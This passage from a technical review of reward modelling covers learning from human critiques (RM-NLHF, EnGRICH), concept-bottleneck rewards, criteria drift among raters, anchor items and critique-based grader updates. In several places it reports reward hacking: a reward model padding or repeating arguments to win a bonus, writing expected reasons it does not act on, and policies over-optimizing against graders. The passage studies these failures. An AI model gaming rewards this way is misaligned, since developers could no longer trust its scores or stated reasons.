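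Suppose that an editor prefers story A to story B for three reasons: A's narrator has a distinct voice, A's ending follows from a choice the hero makes, and B's dialogue only explains the plot. The reward model also picks A. It mentions the narrator and the dialogue, but adds that A has a richer vocabulary and is longer. Here $h = 3$, $g = 4$ and $m = 2$, so precision is 0.5, recall is 0.67 and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 2}{4+3} \approx 0.57.$$

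The critique earns the bonus. If the model had added a fifth argument, about A's title, the score would have been $4/8 = 0.5$ and the critique would have missed the bonus. If the model had picked B, it would have earned nothing, however good its arguments.

The test is stricter when the human critique points out a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake. That error becomes the only human argument that counts. The reward model must find it, and loses the bonus if it adds more than one other core argument.

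The comparison with a human critique matters because models judge critiques much less accurately without it. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or not. GPT-5-mini agreed with these labels 49 per cent of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 86 per cent of the time when it compared their core arguments with the human critique. Even with the comparison, it misjudged about one critique in seven, and the sample is small.

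The reward model also learned to game the bonus. When the researchers used recall alone, it wrote far too many arguments, because recall doesn't penalize extra ones. Using the F1 score stopped this, but in long training runs the model began to repeat the same argument. The scorer now checks for repetition first and gives repetitive critiques a score of zero.

The 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF model agreed with human choices on 73.8 per cent of HelpSteer3 pairs, compared with 71.3 per cent for a version trained only on verdicts. On LitBench, which tests preferences between pieces of creative writing, agreement rose only from 65.4 to 65.8 per cent. The critiques changed more, using 4,436 different adjectives and verbs instead of 1,633, with more words like "unusable" and "incorrect" and fewer like "comprehensive" and "clear". Wang, Wang and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward model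 for 100 steps. Averaged over four language-model judges, the RM-NLHF policy won 52 per cent of comparisons and lost 39 per cent, and it wrote shorter answers. The margin was 23 points with one judge and about 6 with two of the others.

Wang, Liu and colleagues use a similar reward, but multiply the score for reasons by the score for the verdict. A policy trained on their reward model scored 69 per cent on a creative-writing test, against 62 per cent with verdict-only training. However, the reward model's reasons for creative writing matched human reasons only slightly better than before training (0.25 against 0.24). So for creative writing, the method mainly avoided the drop in this match that verdict-only training causes.

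### Extending the reasons to data without critiques

Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 pairs in RM-NLHF's main training set had human critiques. Giving the bonus only on those pairs worked worse than not using it at all, probably because the pairs with and without critiques then gave conflicting signals. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict the reward for a critique when there is no human critique to compare it with. Like any reward model, a fixed predictor became less accurate as the critiques changed during training, but one they kept updating on the human-critiqued pairs stayed accurate. In a test where half the pairs had human critiques, training with the updated predictor worked about as well as having human critiques for all of them.

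The predictor outputs only a number, so it can't show what a critique left out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replace it with a "MetaCritic" that works from written criteria. They began with 12,000 pairs that had human critiques and used a language model, Qwen3.7-Max, to turn each critique into a short list of points that can be checked against the two answers. The MetaCritic has two parts. A rubric generator learns to write such a list from the task and the two answers alone, without seeing the human critique or the verdict. A verifier then compares the reward model's critique with the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If there are $m$, $u$ and $e$ points of each kind, the critique's score is

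$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

In the editor's example, a critique that covers two of the three points but leaves out the ending scores $4/5 = 0.8$. If it instead wrongly claims that the ending comes from nowhere, it scores $4/6 \approx 0.67$, so an error lowers the score more than an omission. Arguments that aren't on the list don't affect the score, so unlike the F1 score in RM-NLHF, it doesn't discourage padding. In practice, EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those from other methods.

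A correct verdict earns $1 + 0.5q$. If all eight of the reward model's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, they all earn 0 and the model has nothing to learn from. EnGRICH then prompts the reward model to revise one of its failed critiques, giving it the list and the verifier's marks but not the right answer. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the failed attempt. The reasons don't have to improve, so the new verdict may still be right by luck.

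The rubric generator keeps learning throughout. On pairs with human critiques, it gets a higher reward when its list ranks the reward model's attempts in the same order as the list drawn from the human critique. On the other 48,000 pairs, four-fifths of the data, it gets a higher reward when its list scores attempts with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. The verdict is therefore the only check on the criteria for these pairs, even though the criteria were supposed to make up for what verdicts leave out. A list that rewarded bullet points would pass this check whenever the better answer happened to have them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts are a coarser signal and that the method does not guarantee agreement with people on new kinds of data.

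They used several methods to train reward models from Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model, then used each reward model to train a smaller policy for 100 steps. The table gives each reward model's average over seven reward-model benchmarks and its policy's results on three tests, all in per cent.

| Training of the reward model | Reward benchmarks | Following exact instructions | General questions | Creative writing |
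|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdicts only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

EnGRICH did best on every measure. Its result on the instruction test is the most convincing, because a program can check the results and the other reward models made the policy slightly worse there. In creative writing, about two-thirds of the gain came from verdicts alone. RM-NLHF did no better than verdict-only training on the benchmarks here, which casts some doubt on the gains its inventors reported, although this version had only a third as many human critiques.

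Two other tests in the study suggest that the human critiques helped only when the method extended them to other data and kept adjusting the criteria. When Li and colleagues froze the rubric generator after its initial training on human critiques, the benchmark average fell to 66.7 per cent. When they rewarded reasons only on the pairs with human critiques, the average was 67.4 per cent. Both results are about the same as training on verdicts alone.

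The researchers also tried training directly on the text of human critiques, which is similar to, but simpler than, distilling an expert's full grading text during policy training. Gemma averaged 65.2 per cent with this method, lower than with verdict-only training. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, scored 61.4 per cent, lower than the 62.9 per cent it scored with no training.

### Predicting named attributes before the preference

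A generative reward model can write one reason and act on another. *Concept-bottleneck* reward models avoid this by calculating the score from named attributes. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use ten: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

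$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x,y),$$

where $c_k$ is the answer's predicted score on attribute $k$ and $w_k$ is the attribute's weight for that prompt. Truthfulness can count for more in a medical question than in a fairy tale. A developer who disagrees with a verdict can look up which attribute decided it.

This only helps if the attribute called "coherence" really measures coherence, so the model needs labels for the attributes as well as for the overall preference. Each label states which of two answers is better on one attribute. Ten labels for every pair would be expensive, so the method asks for the most informative ones. Let $s$ be the unknown label for a given pair and attribute, and let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, about which it is still uncertain. The expected information gain is

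$$\mathrm{EIG} = H\big[\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(s \mid \theta)\,\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[\,p(s \mid \theta)\,\big],$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ averages over plausible versions of the model. Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would select the least informative labels, but their description fits this form. The same quantity appears in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) as the mutual information between a label and the model's parameters.

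Suppose two plausible versions of the model both give story A a 50 per cent chance of being the more coherent. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each separate prediction, so the gain is zero. A label won't show which version is right, because both make the same prediction. If one version instead gives A a 95 per cent chance and the other gives it 5 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The gain is then 0.71 bits, so this comparison is the better one to have labelled.

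In tests with five random seeds, this rule improved the accuracy of the attribute predictions faster than choosing labels at random did. Choosing the labels with the largest predicted variance did not clearly help. Accuracy on the overall preference was about the same for every rule, so the extra labels made the reward model easier to inspect but no better at picking the preferred answer.

A judge based on GPT-4o supplied the attribute labels in this experiment, so we don't yet know whether the rule works with human labellers, who may disagree about what "complexity" means. The fixed list of attributes is a bigger limitation for a concept like good writing. An editor who prefers a story for its narrator's voice can't record that reason, whereas RM-NLHF and EnGRICH can use any reason a person writes down.

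### Whether people's stated reasons are their real ones

These methods treat a written explanation as evidence of why a person made a choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this assumption by asking 50 crowdworkers to pick the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People failed to notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer linking Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

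The experiment shows that people can sincerely defend a choice they never made, but their reasons may still be accurate when nobody swaps the answers. Even in swapped trials, some of the justifications described the original choice. The participants also agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56 per cent of pairs, so many of their choices were probably close calls or careless. An editor who has spent years arguing about stories would probably notice more of the swaps.

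A stated reason can be better to teach a reward model than the real cause of a choice. Wu describes an older experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned its position. A reward model that learned the true cause would favour whatever is on the right, whereas the reasons people gave at least described qualities they wanted in stockings.

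For good writing, the bigger danger is that people leave out what they can't put into words. An editor may prefer a story for its rhythm but write about its plot, because plot is easier to describe. A reward model trained on such critiques would learn to give plot too much weight. Giving the bonus only for correct verdicts reduces this bias, since the editor's choices still reflect the rhythm. But it can't eliminate the bias, because when two critiques reach the same correct verdict, the one about plot still gets a higher reward.

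The reward model's own reasons are open to the same suspicion. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded reasons alone, the model's verdicts stopped following from its critiques, so it had learned to write the expected reasons without using them. Wu also told language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this less than 2 per cent of the time when its earlier reasons were still in the conversation, but 52 per cent of the time when the conversation kept only its verdict. Changing the feature that a critique mentions would be a better test than reading the critique. If a reward model gives wooden dialogue in story B as its reason for preferring story A, an editor can rewrite the dialogue and see whether the verdict changes.

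### Checking the meta-critic

A meta-critic is a reward model that scores critiques instead of answers, and it can be wrong in the same ways as other reward models. If it regularly lists vivid description as a decisive point, the reward model will learn to reward vivid description, and the policy will learn to produce it. People would then have to trace the fault back through two models.

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to check their generated lists of points on 200 questions. It judged whether each point was true of the answers and whether the verifier had marked points correctly. It did not judge whether a list left out anything important, so a list of true but trivial points would pass. GPT-5.5 also judged the quality of the critiques. By its judgements, the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques fell from 26 to 17 per cent when the method rewarded reasons. Human experts could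 check 200 lists in about ten hours, at three minutes each, which is little time compared with collecting 12,000 critiques.

They would need to repeat the check as the policy changes. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH both take their human critiques from HelpSteer3, where people commented on other models' answers, and both trained their policies against a fixed reward model. Old critiques, like old comparisons, may not cover a new policy's faults, and the rubric generator would then have to produce an objection that none of the human critiques in its training data contained.

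## When raters change their standard as they rate

People often discover that they object to something only when they see it in an output. This can happen every round, because each new policy produces outputs the raters haven't seen before.

### How EvalGen chooses its checks

*Who Validates the Validators?*, a 2024 study of EvalGen, gives the clearest account of the problem. EvalGen helps developers build automatic checks that pass or fail a language model's outputs, so a set of these checks is a simple reward model.

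1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, such as a word limit or a positive tone. The user edits, deletes and adds criteria, and chooses whether code or a language model should check each one.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on the outputs.
3. While this happens, the user grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that the checks suggest are bad and outputs that are probably fine.
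4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best agrees with the grades, and a report card shows the user how well the checks match.

Let $c$ be the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and $f$ the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail. Agreement with the user is then

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2c(1-f)}{c + (1-f)}.$$

Each grade covers the whole output, so a thumbs-up counts as passing every criterion, and a thumbs-down doesn't record which criterion the output failed. A good check for web links therefore loses marks when it passes an output that the user rejected for its tone.

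The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses its criteria without asking anyone. The two tasks were summarising 84 medical consultations while leaving out personal details, and writing 100 product descriptions.

| | EvalGen, medical | SPADE, medical | EvalGen, products | SPADE, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Bad outputs caught | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
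| Good outputs wrongly failed | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

EvalGen matched or beat SPADE with fewer checks, and it used only 16 grades per task, while SPADE had all of them. But the researchers, two of whom had graded every output, chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, so they knew what the checks needed to catch. Even then, the medical checks missed two-thirds of the bad summaries, and the product checks rejected about 20 of the 51 good descriptions.

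### Grading changed the criteria

Nine practitioners who had built products with language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Their example task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence.

Five of the nine raters changed their criteria as they graded, which *Who Validates the Validators?* calls *criteria drift*. They wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model gave such answers, both wanted to pass answers in which most items were proper nouns.

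One of the two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule also said twice that they had given a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A selection method that relies on the grades would treat these unreliable ones as evidence about quality. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants answered between 1 and 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8. The researchers attributed this low confidence mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

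The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria were glad they had, and another said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. Grading first probably helps, but the researchers doubted that criteria ever settle completely, because participants had adapted theirs to the behaviour of the particular model they were grading. If they are right, raters would need to revisit the criteria whenever the policy changes. The 40-minute sessions were too short to show how much the criteria would change later.

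### A system that asks people what they mean by respect

EvalGen's users changed their criteria without any prompting. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) built a system that encourages people to reconsider theirs. The system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), is designed to build a separate reward model for each person.

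In the first of two studies, 21 people taught IRDA what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple game. Four characters each own an orchard, and one of them, the agent, moves around picking apples. IRDA sorts recorded games into groups of similar ones and shows the user a typical game from each group. The user explains in a few sentences whether the agent was respectful. A language model then guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others, such as whether the agent picks up rubbish or takes other characters' apples. The user replies, and can judge the first games again.

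Next, IRDA looks for the game about which its own verdict is least certain. If the language model gives "respectful" a probability $p_1$ and "disrespectful" a probability $p_0$, the uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|.$$

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, so IRDA would select that game for rating before one with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The finished reward model is a language model that takes the whole conversation as input and labels each new game as respectful or not.

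In the second study, the researchers asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. After the conversation, participants in both studies labelled 50 cases, and the researchers used 20 of these for testing. The table shows accuracy in per cent, including results from a later version of the paper, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025).

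| Reward model | Examples from each person | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 4 or 6 | 68 | 65 |
| Language model without the reflection step | 4 or 6 | 59 | 53 |
| Small network trained for each person | 30 | 59 | 79 |
| Small network trained on everyone's labels | 30 | 48 | 77 |

For respect, the figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful games, so guessing would score 50 per cent. IRDA did best on respect, using very few examples. On the driving dilemmas, 30 plain labels worked better than a conversation, at least when the network received a prepared list of each dilemma's features. When the personal networks received pictures instead, they scored 67 per cent, about the same as IRDA.

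IRDA's advantage over the version without reflection is hard to interpret because participants labelled the test cases after the conversation. According to the 2024 paper, the simpler version used only what they had said before the reflection step. If the system's suggestion persuades someone that picking up rubbish is part of being respectful, IRDA scores well for including this in its definition, while the simpler version scores worse for using the person's original one. Five participants said that the suggestions had clarified or changed their idea of respect, so this effect may explain part of the 9-point gain.

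Changing standards probably don't explain the whole gain. In the driving study, only one of the nine participants chose to go back and revise their first explanations, yet the gain was 12 points, though with so few participants it could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27. The reflection step may also help people explain a standard they already hold, as Blair and colleagues argue. The researchers could have separated the two effects by asking people to label the same cases before and after the conversation. They also didn't train an agent on any of these reward models, so nobody knows whether participants would have found its behaviour respectful.

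### Rewriting a policy where the labels disagree

Content moderators start with a written policy, but experts can find that its wording doesn't match what they meant. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early way to find the unclear parts. Experts label a small set of examples according to the policy, and GPT-4 uses the policy to label the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons and clarify the wording. They repeat the process until they are satisfied. OpenAI said this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours.

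An editor could use the same method on a rubric. Suppose the rubric penalises clichés, and the model marks down a story in which a pompous character speaks in them. The editor likes the story and changes the rule to cover only narration. The rule now better matches her opinion of the story, which hasn't changed.

A disagreement can also mean that the model misread a clear rule or that the expert made a mistake. If experts keep rewording a policy until the model gives the right labels, they may fit the text to one model. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, tested for unclear wording more directly. They asked a language model to paraphrase each policy, then used a labelling tool based on GPT-4 to apply both versions to the same examples. If the label depends on the wording, the policy is probably ambiguous, so people reviewed only the examples with different labels and revised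 the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9. The method saves a lot of labelling, but it would miss any misreading that occurs under both wordings.

Chakrabarti and colleagues used the resulting policies to train CoPE, a classifier with 9 billion parameters. Many of the policies contradicted each other about the same post, so CoPE had to use the policy it was given and could not rely on what hate speech usually looks like. Its F1 score on hate speech was 91 per cent, compared with 87 for GPT-4o, but its score on harassment was only 73. The method requires policies on which human readers agree with an F1 score of at least 90 per cent. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that highly subjective categories may not meet this requirement, and good writing almost certainly wouldn't.

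OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that likewise read a developer's policy each time they classify something. A developer can change the standard without training a new classifier and can rescore all the old outputs under the new wording. Human labels made under the old policy stay as they were and may no longer apply. Following a policy is also still difficult. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3 per cent on an internal test with several policies, and GPT-5 scored 43.2.

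### Clarification or drift

Suppose an editor liked stories full of similes in the first round but rejects them in the third. She may have realised that the similes were replacing real description, and the next reward model should learn this clarification. Or she may be tired of similes after reading 400 stories by the same policy, in which case someone who reads only one of the stories might not mind them.

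The verdicts look the same in both cases, so a developer needs to change the conditions and see whether the new standard survives.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Repeat some items early and late in a session, and again after a break |
| Anchoring on earlier outputs | Show the same outputs to two groups in different orders |
| The model's suggestions | Give some raters different suggestions, or none |

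If the change passes these tests, and the editor can state the new rule and stands by it when she applies it to old stories, we can reasonably call it a clarification. Some cases will stay unclear. The EvalGen users who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have decided that a stray common noun did no harm, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Getting used to mistakes is dangerous in a training loop, because raters could come to accept a flaw just because the policy keeps repeating it.

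### Re-rating a fixed set

The most useful safeguard is a set of anchor items, which are outputs that raters judge again in every round. If scores for new outputs rise by $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ while scores for the unchanged anchors rise by $\Delta_{\text{anchor}}$, the estimated improvement is

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} - \Delta_{\text{anchor}}.$$

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether raters' standards change with 63 researchers. Each rated six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a published paper on a scale from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues fitted a language-model judge to these ratings and used it to pick six ideas for a second survey, typically about three weeks later. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the first. But the published idea, which appeared in both surveys, scored 0.44 points higher the second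 time, so the apparent improvement disappeared after accounting for the shift in ratings.

The study's title goes further than these averages support. The rise for the repeated idea could plausibly be anything from −0.12 to 1.01 points, and the corrected improvement anything from −0.77 to 0.45, so the data are consistent with a small real improvement or with none. There is stronger evidence that individual ratings are noisy. The correlation between a person's two ratings of the same idea was 0.59, where 1 means an exact match. One person's rating would have to move by 4.4 points for the change to be clearly more than noise. If the errors on different items are independent, detecting a one-point shift in a single expert's standard takes about 20 repeated items.

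Position in the survey, the quality of the preceding ideas and the time of day had no significant effect. This is weak evidence against fatigue, because each survey had only seven ideas and took less than half an hour. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. If raters become more lenient but keep the same priorities, comparisons are safer than scores, because extra leniency raises both answers equally and cancels out.

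But comparisons are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. When they had originally found one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases. The researchers therefore tested their models only on strong preferences. A project that trains a policy over many rounds can't easily do the same, because as the policy improves, it produces more pairs of outputs that are close in quality.

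People rate more consistently when the question is narrower. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked raters how similar two answers were, then repeated some pairs after a delay with the answers in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale.

Language-model judges need anchors too, because developers replace the models with new versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared old and new versions of models that grade essays. All five version changes made the grading harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that the direction and size of such shifts differed between written proposals and code reviews, so anchors should resemble the outputs whose scores they are used to correct. A single correction for the overall score may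 not be enough, because a judge's scores for different qualities can move in opposite directions. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a stricter prompt lowered a judge's scores for four qualities of an answer but slightly raised its score for the fifth, verbosity.

An anchor set also has to stay separate from the examples that experts use to refine a policy. If experts discuss an example and rewrite a rule because of it, their next label for that example will partly reflect the discussion.

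### Raters who have not seen earlier rounds

Anchors can show that raters' standard has changed, but not whether the policy's outputs caused the change. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that seeing AI-generated ideas in the first survey had made the published idea look better in the second. A group that took only the second survey would have helped to test this.

In a training loop, experienced raters and newcomers could judge the same pairs of stories, with some pairs from the starting policy $P_0$ and some from the latest policy, say $P_3$. If the groups agree about $P_0$'s stories but not about $P_3$'s, the experienced raters have probably adapted to the policy. With 100 pairs from each policy and agreement near 75 per cent, the two agreement rates would have to differ by at least about 12 percentage points to stand out from chance.

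The experienced raters may be right, since they have had more time to notice subtle flaws. To find out, the developer can give the newcomers the experienced raters' written criteria and ask them to judge more pairs. If the groups now agree, the experienced raters have learned something they can explain. If they still disagree, the cause might be habit or a skill that is hard to put into words, and an expert from outside the project could look at the disputed pairs.

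In REvolve, Hazra and colleagues had new raters compare the final driving policies. This protects the final result from habits the earlier raters had formed, but it doesn't correct the choices they made during the search.

### Disagreement among experts

A change of raters can look like a change in the standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three editors judge 100 pairs of stories. Two of them always agree, and the third disagrees with them on 40 pairs. A reward model that always follows the majority agrees with two editors on every pair and with the third on 60, an average of 87 per cent. If the third editor is replaced by someone who shares the majority's taste, the average rises to 100 per cent, even though the reward model hasn't improved and no editor has changed their mind. Reporting each editor's agreement separately would make this obvious.

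Real disagreement between raters can be large even about one word. Blair and colleagues' participants used 12 different features to decide whether the agent was respectful, and only one pair of people used the same set. Agreement between their labels was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.46 for the driving dilemmas. This explains why the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing about respect, even with 630 labels.

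Raters can also disagree with each other even when each is consistent. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes checking raters against their own repeated labels instead of an expert's, so that differences in taste don't count as poor work. This is a good way to catch carelessness. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it can't catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

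Some answers reflect no real preference. In one public dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who had rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Averaging over many people doesn't necessarily remove such noise. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others did. Removing these raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

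Before averaging experts' conflicting grades, a developer should ask them how they read the criterion. Two of EvalGen's users had a rule against hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore anything that appeared as a hashtag, while the other accepted "Nike" as long as the model dropped the symbol. Both received the same check, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second user's grades. Clearer wording would have given each user the right check, but if they had shared a product, they would still have had to decide which rule to use.

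## Updating a reward model from a small number of expert critiques

Experts can judge only a small share of the outputs in a training run, even when they agree on a standard. A developer learns more about an output from a written critique than from a choice between two outputs, so a loop built on critiques might need fewer judgements. Ye and Benton tested this idea on short stories and research plans. A stronger language model wrote every critique and score in place of human experts, so the results show how well a weaker model can learn a stronger model's standard, which may be easier than learning a human editor's.

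In the basic version of their loop, each round of training ends when the expert's scores for the policy's outputs begin to fall. The expert then critiques new outputs, the researchers update the reward model with these critiques, and the same policy continues training.

### Two tasks and a stand-in expert

For the stories, the policy was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It wrote stories of about 1,000 words on topics of one to five words. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1, which was instructed to write a detailed critique and then give a score from 0 to 100. It was also told to insist on logical coherence and to dislike clichés and overt philosophising. When Opus graded the same story several times, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

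For the research plans, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. The expert was Claude Opus 4.5. A score of 50 represented the work of a median alignment researcher, and 100 that of a world-class one.

In both tasks, the reward model began as the same model as the policy, prompted with grading instructions. The policy wrote several outputs for each prompt, and the training algorithm rewarded each one according to its *advantage*, its score minus the average score for that prompt. Each step of story training used 64 stories, eight on each of eight topics, with no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

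### Performance gap recovered

To set a ceiling, Ye and Benton also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. The average expert score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans before the outputs became too repetitive to continue. *Performance gap recovered* is the share of this rise that a cheaper method achieves:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - S_0}{S_{\max} - S_0}.$$

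Here $S_0$ is the untrained policy's average expert score, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling and $S$ is the score with the cheaper method. If the untrained story writer averaged 30 points (an invented figure), the ceiling would be 69. A policy that averaged 43.7 would have recovered 13.7 of the 39 points in the gap, or 35 per cent.

Recovering 100 per cent means doing as well as training directly on scores from the expert, Opus. Because Opus's scores set this ceiling, training towards a kind of story that Opus overrates would count as progress. Ye and Benton did not ask human readers whether the stories had improved.

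The table compares the methods. The savings are relative to the number of expert gradings in direct training, and a dash means that Ye and Benton report no result for that task.

| How the reward model used the expert's gradings | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (unrevised grader) | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric, rewritten each round | up to 35%, 50 times fewer gradings | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
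| A few example gradings, the same for every prompt | little effect | little effect |
| A few example gradings for each prompt | about 35%, about 5,000 gradings | no gain |
| Fine-tuning on full grading texts, fewer gradings | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on full grading texts, more gradings | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on critiques without scores | about 80% | – |
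| Fine-tuning on scores without critiques | over-optimized within 200 steps | – |

### Changing the grader's instructions

The unrevised grader did much better on the plans than on the stories, perhaps because Haiku was the stronger model. Even these results relied on some help from the expert, who graded outputs every 50 to 100 steps so that the researchers could use the policy from just before the expert's scores began to fall.

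Opus stood in for an expert writing a rubric by hand. To write a rubric, it compared its own gradings of ten outputs with the weak grader's and looked for what the weak grader had missed. Rubrics written from the same ten gradings could vary considerably in quality, so the researchers generated 20 candidates for the stories and ten for the plans. They measured how well each reproduced the expert's scores on 800 stories or 960 plans, then averaged the scores from the best three. After every 50 steps of policy training, the expert graded 100 outputs to check for over-optimization.

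Four rounds of this process used about 3,000 expert gradings for the stories. Most went into comparing rubrics and checking the policy, since writing a rubric takes only ten. A developer would therefore save more expert time by finding ways to test rubrics with fewer expert gradings than by writing rubrics from fewer examples.

For the stories, rubrics recovered 35 per cent of the gap, or about 14 points, compared with 3 points for the unrevised grader. For the plans, rubrics did no better than the unrevised grader, recovering 35 per cent of the gap compared with 39 per cent. That difference is only 0.7 points on the 100-point scale, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so it doesn't show that rubrics made the plans worse.

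Showing the grader five complete gradings by the expert was less useful. With some of these prompts, the grader agreed well with the expert at the start, but the policy over-optimized against them faster than against rubrics. Giving each story topic its own examples worked about as well as rubrics, until the stories became extremely long and began switching between languages. Ye and Benton also tried using the critiques to improve the policy's instructions without changing its parameters. This recovered none of the gap for the stories and 25 per cent of it for the plans.

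### Why later rubrics helped so little

Neither policy improved much after the first round or so of rubric revision. In the later story rounds, the grader already gave nearly all stories close to the top score, even with a new rubric. Nearly equal scores give training little guidance. The algorithm also rescales the score differences within each group, which can turn small random variations into large advantages.

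The later stories were also harder to grade. After 350 steps of training, rubrics written from fresh critiques generally agreed with the expert less than rubrics had at the start. By then, training had removed the faults that the weak grader could detect and left the ones it couldn't. A rubric can include an instruction to look for plots that don't make sense, but the grader still has to recognize them. Ye and Benton similarly conclude that optimization makes it harder to correct the grader's judgement through its prompt.

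The critiques themselves still contained useful information in later rounds, because training the grader on them worked much better.

### Training the grader on full critiques

Fine-tuning changes the grader's parameters instead of its instructions. In the simplest version, the grader learns to reproduce the expert's whole grading text, including the critique, the deliberation about the score and the score. The researchers collected a large first batch of gradings and then updated the grader at fixed intervals, without checking for over-optimization.

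For stories, the version that used the most gradings began with 20,000, added 10,000 at each update, every 800 steps, and recovered the whole gap. The version that used the fewest began with 3,000, added 1,500 every 500 steps, and recovered about 80 per cent. It fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds, which different settings might have prevented. For the plans, 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 every 250 steps were enough to recover the whole gap.

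The first batch must be large because fine-tuning the story grader on a small one makes it agree with the expert less than it did before. As the number of gradings grows, agreement rises past its original level. An editor who fine-tuned a grader on 200 excellent critiques might therefore do worse than one who turned ten critiques into a rubric.

Ye and Benton also tested whether the later updates helped. They trained a policy from scratch against the reward model from each of several successive rounds. The reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from near the starting policy, but the later ones agreed better on stories from after several hundred training steps. The reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the one from the first round did not.

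### Critiques without scores, and scores without critiques

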